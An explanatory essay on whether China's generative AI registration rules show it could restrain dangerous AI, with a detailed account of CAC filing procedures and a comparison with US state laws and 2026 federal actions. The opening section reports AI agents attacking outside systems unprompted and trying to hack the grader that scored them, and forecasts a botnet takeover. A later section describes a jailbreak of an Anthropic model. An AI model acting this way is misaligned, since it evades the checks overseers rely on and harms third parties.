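# Do China's generative AI rules show that it could and would restrain dangerous AI capabilities?

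## What is the argument, and what would it have to show?

China has had binding rules for generative AI, the software behind chatbots and image generators, since 15 August 2023. The rules are called the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Interim Measures), and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, leads their enforcement. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must carry out a security assessment and file information about its algorithms. Much of the work is content safety, which means keeping a model from producing illegal or politically forbidden text or images, such as text that contradicts the official version of a historical event.

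People who fear a catastrophe from AI worry mostly about frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable level that exists. A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause mass harm, such as giving an untrained person serious help with a biological weapon. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes how that might happen. His example starts from a real incident in 2026, in which a swarm of OpenAI's software agents attacked outside computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The real incident did little economic damage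 and hurt no one. It is evidence of how such agents can behave, but the takeover of the internet is Amodei's forecast.

As a remedy, many of these people propose capability restraint, which means delaying, limiting or forgoing the training, internal use or release of a model because of what it can do. OpenAI provided a small example after the same incident. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July 2026 Amodei signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", as did OpenAI's chief scientist and senior staff at Meta and Google DeepMind. The statement asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026)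 adds that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Requiring developers to do so would involve governments, and Americans ask first about China's.

### "China won't slow down"

The journalist Derek Thompson often hears the same argument when he talks to people about AI safety, and he sets it out in four steps in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026). America must slow AI development before it builds a machine that escapes human control. America can't slow down unless China does. China won't slow down. Therefore America can't slow down either. Thompson objects that people around the AI industry base a whole national strategy on the claim about China just after telling him they aren't experts on China.

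Some writers reject the second step. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates that the safety laws then under discussion in the United States would cost about 1% of what it costs to train a model, and perhaps 2% with the next round of demands. He compares that with a tenfold American lead in computing power. On those numbers, the United States could still train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of 10 times. *Regulate or Compete?*, a post on AI governance, also concludes that the American lead leaves room for guardrails, and adds that China does not put AI leadership above every other goal. These arguments support modest rules on testing and disclosure. They don't cover a real slowdown, where China's response would still matter, and Alexander notes that most people who discuss a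 pause want a mutual one.

The most direct recent evidence looks discouraging, but we can infer little from it about how Beijing would treat an offer of restraint on equal terms. In his September essay, Amodei asked for coordination with China, and within days Beijing likened the plan to a Cold War script (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also urged Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. A commerce ministry would have objected to that part whatever its government thought about slowing down.

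### The argument from regulation

Some writers cite the Interim Measures as evidence against the claim that China won't slow down. The argument below combines points made by different writers.

1. China imposes binding rules that companies must satisfy before they release generative AI services to the public.
2. The rules cost Chinese companies something.
3. Enforcing such rules shows that the state has the capacity to restrain AI developers.
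4. Imposing them in spite of the cost shows that the leadership has the will to do so.
5. So China could be a partner in capability restraint.

Capacity here means the state's ability to detect that a developer is crossing a limit and to make it stop. Asia Society's *Picking the Rose, Leaving the Thorn* recounts how Chinese regulators blocked the share listing of Ant Financial, the payments company tied to Alibaba. The case showed that the state can stop a company, but it barely tested detection, because a company cannot list its shares in secret, while a developer could at least try to train a model in secret.

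Will means the leadership's readiness to accept what China would lose through capability restraint, either alone or if rivals do the same. Beijing would clearly show will if it ordered a finished Chinese model shelved because the model could break into power grids, knowing that Chinese industry and the Chinese military would have to do without it. A government may be able to give such an order but not want to, or it may want to but have no way of finding out which model to shelve.

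The inference that China would restrain dangerous AI capabilities depends on the premise that its existing rules burden its companies. If they don't, Beijing gave up nothing by imposing them, and its choice tells us little about what else it would give up. Observers of China disagree about whether the rules hurt the industry. In *How Tight AI Regs Hurt Chinese Firms*, published anonymously in the newsletter ChinaTalk, L-squared grants that the CAC softened its April 2023 draft before issuing the final text, but argues that the rules reach more companies than analysts first thought and do the industry real harm. Zhang (2024), by contrast, argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the measures offer the Chinese public little protection and help the industry by spreading information and coordinating the people who build it. If Zhang is right, the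 rules are closer to industrial policy than to a sacrifice, and so tell us little about whether Beijing would restrain dangerous capabilities.

The fullest recent statement of the first premise comes from Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*. Madeline Carr sees "a China-shaped hole" in the story that American AI executives tell, in which China is difficult and the last to join a system of governance that the United States and its allies have yet to build. She points out that China has been building one in stages: rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022, rules on synthetic media from January 2023, then the Interim Measures. She compares their assessments and filings with the independent evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside AI companies, and finds that the Chinese mechanisms are not identical but "perform some of the same functions." She also cites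 the third version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2026, which covers loss of control and the misuse of chemical, biological and nuclear technology. That document is non-binding guidance, so it can't support a premise about binding rules, though it may indicate what worries officials. Carr describes the mechanisms that exist, and does not think other countries should simply copy them. Whether Beijing would use them to hold back a frontier model is a separate question.

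The physicist Max Tegmark, who is prominent among those who fear losing control of AI, has gone further and offered a motive. In an account carried by Newsio (2024), he repeated a story he had heard from Elon Musk. In this story, Musk told senior Chinese officials in early 2023 that if anyone built a superintelligence, it would control China and the Communist Party would not. Some of the officials had reportedly never considered this and reacted strongly, and China issued its first AI regulations within a month. Musk gave a similar account in July 2023, when the South China Morning Post quoted him as saying that "no government wants to find itself unseated by a digital superintelligence."

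If the story is right, fear of losing control helped to produce the rules, which would make them much stronger evidence that China is willing to restrain dangerous AI capabilities. But the story is weak evidence, because both versions rely on one man's impression of a conversation and the dates fit only loosely. Carr's chronology shows that China was regulating algorithms in 2022 and synthetic media by January 2023, before the warning could have had much effect.

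### The reply: controlling content is not restraining capabilities

Critics of the argument can accept that China regulates AI, that it enforces its rules, and even that the rules hurt AI developers. But they deny that China's control over what a chatbot says is good evidence that it is ready to limit what a model can do.

A company can meet a content rule with filters, cleaned training data and trained refusals while leaving the model's other abilities largely unchanged. A model that never mentions a banned subject may still write effective malware. The rules also apply mainly to services offered to the public, one of the changes L-squared notes in the final text, but a dangerous model could do harm while still inside the company that trained it. Finally, censorship serves a long-standing interest of the Communist Party, whereas restraining capabilities would require the Party to give up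 economic and military strength to avoid a danger it may not believe in.

The evidence supports this reply up to a point. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) studied the rules on recommendation algorithms, the rules on synthetic media and the draft rules on generative AI, and found that information control was a central goal of all three. It also found provisions that have little to do with censorship, such as limits on price discrimination and protections for workers whose shifts an algorithm sets. The Asia Society paper likewise describes rules that both serve the Party's control and protect people from deepfakes. It would therefore be an overstatement for the reply to treat the rules as only censorship. The reply depends only on the narrower claim that the rules barely address dangerous capabilities and loss of control.

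*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post from within the AI risk community on the forum LessWrong, gives that narrower claim some support. It criticizes leading Chinese companies for neither testing new frontier models for dangerous capabilities before deployment nor following published safety policies, the documents in which a developer commits itself to precautions. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies, documented no safety testing before it released its v3.2 model with open weights. Because the model's parameters are public, anyone can run or alter it and nobody can recall it. Yet the post also argues that the Chinese government already has the tools to make safety policies compulsory if it wishes. It therefore supports the argument about China's capacity, while giving reason not to read much into current practice.

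Scott Alexander's essay doesn't discuss the CAC's rules, but it is relevant to whether China would restrain dangerous AI. He argues that the Chinese "don't really believe in recursive self-improvement or superintelligence" (recursive self-improvement is AI that builds better AI), and that China plans to stay a year or two behind the United States in models while winning on applications such as robots and drones. A leadership that thinks this way has no reason to give anything up to guard against superintelligence, and less reason to race for it than Americans suppose. Thompson's interviews suggest that the picture has since become less clear, at least for the companies. A transcript leaked from a closed investor meeting in May 2026 shows that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is committed to building AI that matches human experts in every field. But Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment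 told Thompson that China's political leadership has not been drawn to that idea in the way that American safety advocates have.

### Restraint alone and restraint by agreement

"Would China slow down?" is two questions, because a state can hold back on its own or as part of a deal. Amodei's plan includes both kinds of restraint. Anthropic commits to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, whatever anyone else does. Companies in democratic countries then agree on common standards and limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) starts with a deal, in which Washington and Beijing would lead a group of countries that limits the size of training runs and restricts dangerous research.

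The kind of restraint a government would accept depends on how it sees the AI race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing whatever the other does, but both prefer joint restraint to a joint race. A government that sees AI this way will never stop alone, but it might sign a treaty it could verify. We therefore can't infer from its refusal to go first whether it would accept a deal. Sheehan told Thompson that this dynamic is real, though he doubts that superintelligence would give its owner the decisive military advantage that some in Washington expect. A smaller advantage would give governments less reason to race.

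In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) argues that the AI race is not an ordinary arms race but a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes, because nobody knows how to control what it would have built. A government that accepted this would have a selfish reason to stop its own companies even without a treaty. Tegmark expects the United States and China each to adopt binding safety standards out of national self-interest, as they did for medicines and aircraft, and only then to harmonize them and press other countries to follow. If he is right, restraint would begin with domestic regulators, so China's record of regulating at home matters a good deal. That record matters less if the prisoner's dilemma is the better model, since Beijing adopted the Interim Measures without asking Washington for anything in return.

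An agreement would make restraint less of a disadvantage for each side, because its rival would give something up too. It would also require more of the state, which would have to prove to suspicious foreigners that its companies were complying. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two governments to use their September 2026 dialogue to discuss loss of control and ways of moderating the speed of AI development. It acknowledged the lack of trust and expected no treaty from the meeting. There is some interest on the Chinese side, at least among scholars, though their taking part in discussions does not commit the leadership to anything. Pekingnology, a newsletter about China, reported that Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined Tegmark in a Capitol Hill discussion of the risks of advanced AI, convened by Senator Bernie Sanders in spring 2026.

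For the argument to hold, the Chinese record has to cover much more than public chatbots. To establish capacity, it would have to show that officials can find out what a developer is training or using internally, and can stop it before the weights are on the internet. To establish will, it would have to show the leadership accepting slower AI progress for the sake of a limit, preferably one on what models can do. For restraint by international agreement, it would also have to show that China is willing to let outsiders check its compliance, which no domestic rule requires.

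## What must a company do before releasing a chatbot in China?

Chinese regulators adapted their procedure for chatbots from a filing duty they had created for the algorithms behind news feeds and online shops. The wording of the duty hardly changed, but officials came to apply it very differently. By 2024 they were testing chatbots themselves before the public could use them.

### Three regulations and a shared phrase

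The recommendation algorithm provisions of March 2022 apply to services that choose what a user sees, such as short-video feeds, search results and shopping pages. *A Panorama of China's AI Regulations*, by three lawyers at the firm Han Kun (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), lists the main duties. Providers must observe limits on price discrimination and let users switch off personalization. If the service could influence public opinion, the provider must also file its algorithm with the regulator and assess its security.

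The deep synthesis provisions of January 2023 cover software that generates text, speech, music, images or virtual people. They require filings from companies that supply the technology to other businesses as well as from those that offer it to the public. Baidu has therefore filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its consumer app and website and once for its business products, according to Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Bit Wise is the pseudonym of a ChinaTalk contributor who interviewed Chinese lawyers about the process between April and June 2024.

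Article 17 of the Interim Measures then applied the same two duties, a security assessment and an algorithm filing, to generative AI services. The CAC issued all three regulations jointly with the ministries for industry and public security. The market regulator also co-signed the first. The Interim Measures had seven issuers, including the economic planning agency, the education and science ministries and the broadcasting regulator.

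All three are departmental rules, which bind companies but rank below laws passed by the national legislature and below the administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) compares the Chinese and British registers. It describes China's system as moving from policy guidance in 2021 to binding rules in 2022 and 2023, then to detailed technical standards from 2025.

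The filing duty in each regulation applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity". A 2018 CAC rule had already used the phrase for forums, blogs, chat groups and live streams, which could sway public opinion or bring people together to act. None of the three regulations gives a test for it. Pi and colleagues found that in practice the phrase covers every AI service open to the public, including chatbots, image generators and public APIs (interfaces through which other software can use a model), even if the developer is foreign. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials sometimes apply it to products meant only for businesses.

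So the trigger for the rules is a service's audience, and even a weak chatbot needs approval if anyone can download it.

### Filing, registration and enrollment

Two separate procedures have grown out of Article 17, and people often confuse them.

Algorithm filing puts an algorithm's purpose and workings on record with the CAC. The 2022 provisions give a provider ten working days after launch to file, so filing was evidently intended as a record rather than a permit. Bit Wise's sources called it relatively easy and largely a formality.

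A company must complete generative AI registration before it can launch a public chatbot. It submits many more documents, and officials test the model, sometimes over several rounds, before they accept the application. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for this consultation and testing. A Chinese lawyer told Bit Wise that the practice had come first and formal legislation might follow.

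Local internet regulators also handle a lighter procedure for apps that simply call a model that has already passed the full review. The Beijing internet regulator's *Notice on Registered Generative AI Services in Beijing* (2026) explains that such apps may go online once they have completed it. English sources usually translate the Chinese name for this procedure, *dengji*, as "registration" and call the full review "filing" (*beian*). Readers of English news reports can easily mistake registration for the full review, so "local enrollment" is a safer name.

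| Procedure | Who needs it | What officials do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Providers of recommendation, synthetic media and generative AI services that could influence public opinion | Check the documents |
| Generative AI registration | Providers that offer the public a generative AI service of their own | Review a larger set of documents and test the model before launch |
| Local enrollment | Providers whose app calls a registered model | Record the app locally and let it go online |

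Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many companies merely register their security assessments with local CAC offices and need no license. Matt Sheehan concluded that regulators had turned registration into something like licensing, because they withheld their acceptance until the model satisfied them. For public chatbots, the interviews in Bit Wise support Sheehan, because officials get access to a product before launch and can keep it offline. Zhang's description fits local enrollment better. For a company with its own model and a public product, "license" is the more accurate word, even though Article 17 mentions only an assessment and a filing.

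### What the company prepares

Suppose that Qinghe, an imaginary start-up in Hangzhou, has trained its own language model and wants to offer the public a chatbot.

Qinghe typically starts with the online algorithm filing. It uploads its business license, a letter of commitment, the record or license for its website, and identity documents for its legal representative and the employee responsible for the algorithm. It then writes a security self-assessment on a CAC template. There are seven templates for different kinds of algorithm, and those for generative AI focus on national security, misinformation and harmful output. Qinghe also has to describe the product, including how users reach the chatbot, the number of monthly users and the protections for minors. Since 9 November 2026, a single website has handled filings for algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, according to the CAC's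 *Notice on the Launch of the Filing System for New Internet Technologies and Applications* (2026).

The registration takes far more work, most of which is set out in a technical standard. The first version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024), came from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, and practitioners call it TC260-003. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it on 1 November 2025. The new standard is based on the 2024 document, still lists 31 risks, and keeps the same minimum sizes for keyword lists and question banks.

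They also removed a requirement to assess the chip supply chain, a rule that anyone building on another company's model must choose a registered one, and a passage on long-term dangers such as self-replicating AI. They added regular checks for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and duties for models that run on a phone or other device.

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, which is not legally binding, as Bit Wise explains in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, a guide to the 2024 draft. Most of the standard's numbers are in an appendix labeled "for reference". Companies follow them anyway because officials judge applications against them, and Pi and colleagues call the standard a de facto benchmark. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, as did universities and a research institute of the public security ministry.

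Everything in the standard refers to its list of 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial, such as copyright infringement and leaked trade secrets, and seven concern individual rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two, inaccurate and useless answers, apply to sensitive uses such as medical advice.

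**Training data.** Before Qinghe collects text from a source, it samples the content. If more than 5% is illegal or "unhealthy", it must not use that source. It samples again after collection and applies the same limit. It needs several sources for each language and each type of data, and it must balance foreign material with domestic material. It keeps a license, contract, collection record or user authorization for the data. Then it filters all the data with keywords, software classifiers and human spot checks.

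The written requirements on personal information are strict. An assessor draws at least 4,000 items from the training data, and every item that contains personal information must have the consent of the person concerned or another legal basis. A company that trains on text from the open web would struggle to follow this rule literally. Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on copyright and tracing data to its source are hard to enforce, and L-squared has argued that companies can use forbidden data and hide it from regulators. The Georgetown University researchers who translated the Standardization Administration's text also doubt that officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

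**Annotators.** People who label data or rate answers for training must pass an assessment before they start. Qinghe writes separate rules for labels that make the model more useful and labels that make it safer. A second person reviews every safety label.

**Keywords.** Qinghe compiles at least 10,000 blocked or suspicious terms and updates the list at least once a week. The list must include at least 200 terms for each of the eight political and social risks and 100 for each kind of discrimination. Those minimums total 2,500, so Qinghe decides how to distribute the other 7,500. The standard sets no minimum for copyright, privacy or any other risk.

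**Test questions.** The main question bank holds at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. Qinghe also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. Those it should answer include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". A model that avoids every political topic will therefore fail, so Qinghe has to teach it which questions to refuse and how to answer the rest acceptably. Qinghe updates the banks at least once a month.

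The company then tests its data and its model. These are the sample sizes and pass marks in GB/T 45654-2025:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, human check | 4,000 items for each type (text, images, audio, video) | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, software check | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers, human check | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
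| Model's answers, software check | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The standard applies the 90% mark to the model's own answers, before any other software filters or changes them. Adding a filter can't raise that score, so Qinghe has to change the model itself, through cleaner data or further training. The finished chatbot, with its filters on, should do better than 90%, though the mark may still look low for a censorship rule, since a model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000.

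An obvious weakness of the tests is that the company itself writes the questions, draws the sample and marks the answers. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it, but doesn't require new questions for the final test. A company may hire an outside assessor of its choice, but according to the insiders Bit Wise cites, almost none had done so by 2024.

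Officials seem to treat the published numbers as minimums. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, reported that provincial regulators often wanted higher scores. It advised clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000, and to show a refusal rate of 97% instead of 95%. NetEase profits when companies believe compliance is hard, so its figures may be too high.

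### The officials' own tests

Qinghe now submits its security self-assessment, user service agreement, annotation rules, keyword list and test questions. It also creates test accounts for the provincial branch of the CAC so that officials can question the chatbot before its release.

The next step is less clear, because the CAC doesn't publish its test methods. Some of Bit Wise's sources said that provincial offices run their own tests, and others said they only forward the documents to the central CAC in Beijing. Practice may differ between provinces. Some lawyers believed that the CAC hires outside agencies for the testing. All the insiders expected content safety to come first.

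If officials dislike the answers, Qinghe fine-tunes the model and tries again. One lawyer said that a company can't really fail, since it can always adjust the model and resubmit, though some companies repeat this for a long time. Restraining dangerous capabilities might require officials to reject a model permanently because of what it can do, and the lawyers describe nothing like that.

The process has probably changed since those interviews. Lawyers described it as unsettled in 2024, and one said the CAC was struggling with the number of applications and might reserve the full review for riskier models. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the procedure and reduce its cost to companies. The local enrollment route spares officials a full review of every app built on a model they have already approved.

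### Duties after launch

Once Qinghe has its registration number, it can open the chatbot to the public. It must display that number and the model's name prominently or on the product page. Some app stores also require an algorithm filing number before they list a new app, according to Pi and colleagues.

Qinghe must keep monitoring its users as well as its model. It scans what they type and must suspend service to people who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy material. TC260-003 set the threshold at three times in a row or five times in a day. Under the 2025 standard, each company sets and announces its own. Qinghe also employs monitoring staff in proportion to the size of the service, handles complaints within a set time, and lets users opt out of having their conversations used for training, through a setting no more than four clicks away.

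A company must repeat its internal safety assessment when it makes an important update to the model, though the standard does not define "important". It must report changes to the information on file to the regulator within ten working days. A company that closes a recommendation service has twenty working days to cancel its filing.

Two later sets of binding rules add to these duties. Since September 2025 the labeling measures have required providers to mark AI-generated content with labels people can see or hear and with hidden marks in the file's metadata. In 2026 the government issued measures on human-like interactive services, such as AI companions. Xie and colleagues regard the 2026 measures as the latest part of a regulatory system that is now largely in place. Both sets of rules deal with how an AI service presents itself to people and treats them, and they would affect Qinghe's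 chatbot whether its model was weak or strong.

### What the public record shows

The CAC publishes the names of the services that pass. It counted 190 registered models in August 2024. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the full registration and 435 apps had completed local enrollment, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026, the totals were 1,245 services and 955 apps, according to the CAC's *Announcement on Registered Generative AI Services, September to October 2026* (2026).

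In September and October 2026, officials registered 133 services, more than two a day. Provincial offices share the work, and many of these products are probably simple, but at that pace officials can hardly study each model in depth. Registration also seems to be widely available, rather than reserved for a few companies Beijing trusts. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen encourages applications with subsidies of up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm.

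The list of algorithm filings is separate and much larger. In November 2025 it held 5,822 entries from 3,787 organizations, and about 87% of the entries concerned generative AI. Three quarters of the organizations had filed only one algorithm. Tencent had filed the most, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23 and Baidu with 19. DeepSeek had filed two, the first of which appeared in June 2024, seven months before the launch that made the company famous.

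The lists help outsiders see where the industry is concentrated. Beijing had more than 200 registered models in January 2026, about 30% of the national total, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). The lists also show that foreign companies go through the same process. Apple's AI features for phones were among the seven services in the Beijing internet regulator's *Announcement on Seven Registered On-Phone Generative AI Services* (2026).

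Searching has become easier too. Pi and colleagues had to download and combine Word files for their study because the CAC offered no search tool. Visitors to the new website can look up an entry by company, name or number, according to ITHome's *CAC Launches Filing System for New Internet Technologies and Applications* (2026).

The lists contain much less about the review itself. A public entry in the algorithm register gives the algorithm's name and category, the company, the product, its main purpose and a number. The regulator keeps the self-assessments, keyword lists, test questions and scores private. The CAC doesn't publish unsuccessful applications or say how many rounds a model needed. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in the country, of which about 45% had registered. But 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have planned to launch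 a public service, so the share of unregistered models can't be treated as a failure rate.

The public record also shows few model updates. The CAC's announcement for September and October 2026 recorded a change to only one existing registration. Companies revise their models far more often than that, so the record evidently omits most revisions. An outsider can learn that a chatbot passed the test, but not how capable its model was at the time or how much the model has changed since.

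## Are China's rules stricter than those of the United States?

Which country is stricter depends on what a model can do and who can use it. China is clearly stricter about ordinary chatbots. Qinghe, the imaginary start-up in Hangzhou, needs official approval before it can offer its chatbot to the public, while a similar start-up in San Francisco would not. But in June 2026, the US government forced a leading developer to take its two most advanced models offline the same day it received the order.

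### What makes China's rules burdensome

Matt Sheehan writes in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026) that China has had "the world's most extensive and burdensome AI regulations" for four years. He counts more than half a dozen binding national regulations. The early ones protected the censorship system. Over the past two years, officials have added rules on labeling AI-generated content, psychological harm to users and job losses.

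Sheehan uses "burden" mostly to mean the work of vetting data and testing models before launch, and the wait for officials to accept the results. After the Interim Measures took effect in 2023, some companies waited several months. Others gave up on generative AI after seeing the requirements and moved into industrial uses of AI. Sheehan considers these demands far heavier than anything in President Trump's June 2026 executive order on testing frontier models, or in the longer draft that preceded it.

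Sheehan's account is good evidence that China imposes binding rules before release. But he describes compliance work and does not present it as a limit on dangerous capabilities. He names control of information as the main goal of the 2023 regulation, and he wants to persuade Americans that they can regulate AI and still compete. He also thinks the burden has become lighter. Regulators had only a crude grasp of algorithms in 2022, he says, but after years of meetings with companies their enforcement is more streamlined and reasonable.

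Sheehan published his commentary on 3 June, the day after Trump signed the order. Officials had not yet implemented the order, so he could compare Chinese practice only with its text. Nine days later, the US government went well beyond that text.

### What California and New York require

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, and the states supply many of its binding rules, as Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) note in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. Two state laws deal directly with frontier models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

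SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only very large training runs reach. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and address catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its examples include a model that helps with a biological weapon and one that evades its developer's control.

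When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and it may not punish employees who warn of a catastrophic danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

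SB 53 also covers a developer's internal use of its own models. The developer's published framework must address catastrophic risks from that use, and the developer must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks. The Interim Measures have no equivalent, because they exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public.

However, neither state has officials decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The developer sets its own limits and runs its own tests. Under SB 53, California can punish a company for lying about a danger or breaking its published framework, but it cannot stop a company from releasing a dangerous model whose dangers the company has described honestly.

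The state laws also face opposition from President Trump. In December 2025 he signed an order that aims to scale back state AI regulation and directs his advisers to work with Congress on a federal law to override it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, so they will stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

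### A voluntary testing order

Federal policy began to change in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. The administration drafted an order under which developers could give the government their most powerful models 90 days before release. Trump canceled the signing ceremony a few hours before it was due to start. According to Sheehan, Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China. The version he signed on 2 June shortened the period to 30 days.

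The order appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It instructs agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These partners get early access partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses. The order places the 30 days before the trusted partners receive the model, whereas Sheehan describes them as running up to public release.

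The US rules therefore apply to models with a dangerous capability, whereas China's apply to models offered to the public. But the benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so a model would not qualify because it could help someone make a biological weapon or because it resisted human control.

Participation is also optional. The order bars using its testing provisions to create a mandatory license or approval for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as expanding voluntary oversight without imposing formal licensing. A commentary in Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, argued that Trump could not lawfully have gone further without a statute authorizing it, and that the courts would quickly stop any attempt.

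### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, the US government used a different power in a letter to Anthropic. It invoked export controls, which restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to bar all foreign nationals from the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Presumably it had no quick way to sort its users by nationality.

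Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting around the safeguards that stop Fable from helping with cyberattacks. The company said the technique essentially involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It also said that its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before launch.

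Outsiders can't judge whether Fable was unusually dangerous, because Anthropic had a commercial interest in minimizing the problem and the government did not publish its evidence. But the dispute was about how much the model could help an attacker, which no Chinese content rule addresses.

The ban ended in stages. On 26 June the government let some "trusted" domestic organizations use Mythos 5, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 by 1 July, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Officials did not immediately explain what had changed, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which new safeguards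 or assurances, if any, had satisfied them.

### Has Washington created a licensing system?

OpenAI soon had to deal with the same officials. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and said the government had requested this. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July the administration approved a broad release.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats these events as parts of one system, though its author, Adam Conner, accepts that no single step amounts to licensing. He thinks the ban on Anthropic's models threatened every other developer, so OpenAI's consent to a limited release was not really voluntary. The government now sets the standards, helps choose the early users and decides when the public gets the model. Conner concedes that the action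 against Mythos may have been legitimate. He objects to the secrecy and the lack of authority from Congress, which would let a president favor friendly companies or punish hostile ones.

Conner made the case again in October on the legal site Lawfare. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that outsiders still don't know which models the government's testing framework covers or who may read it. Since Conner wrote both articles, they count as one opinion. But *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the political right, had reached the same conclusion in June. It cites the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation of its author's earlier prediction that the supposedly voluntary order would establish compulsory approval.

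The prediction in Just Security that courts would stop a licensing scheme concerned a formal permit system that a company could challenge, so it doesn't refute this. If developers comply with informal requests because they fear something worse, courts may never hear a case. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order it received but still obeyed it. "De facto licensing" fairly described what happened to the few frontier developers in June and July, though if one company refused to comply, that could show how weak the government's legal position is.

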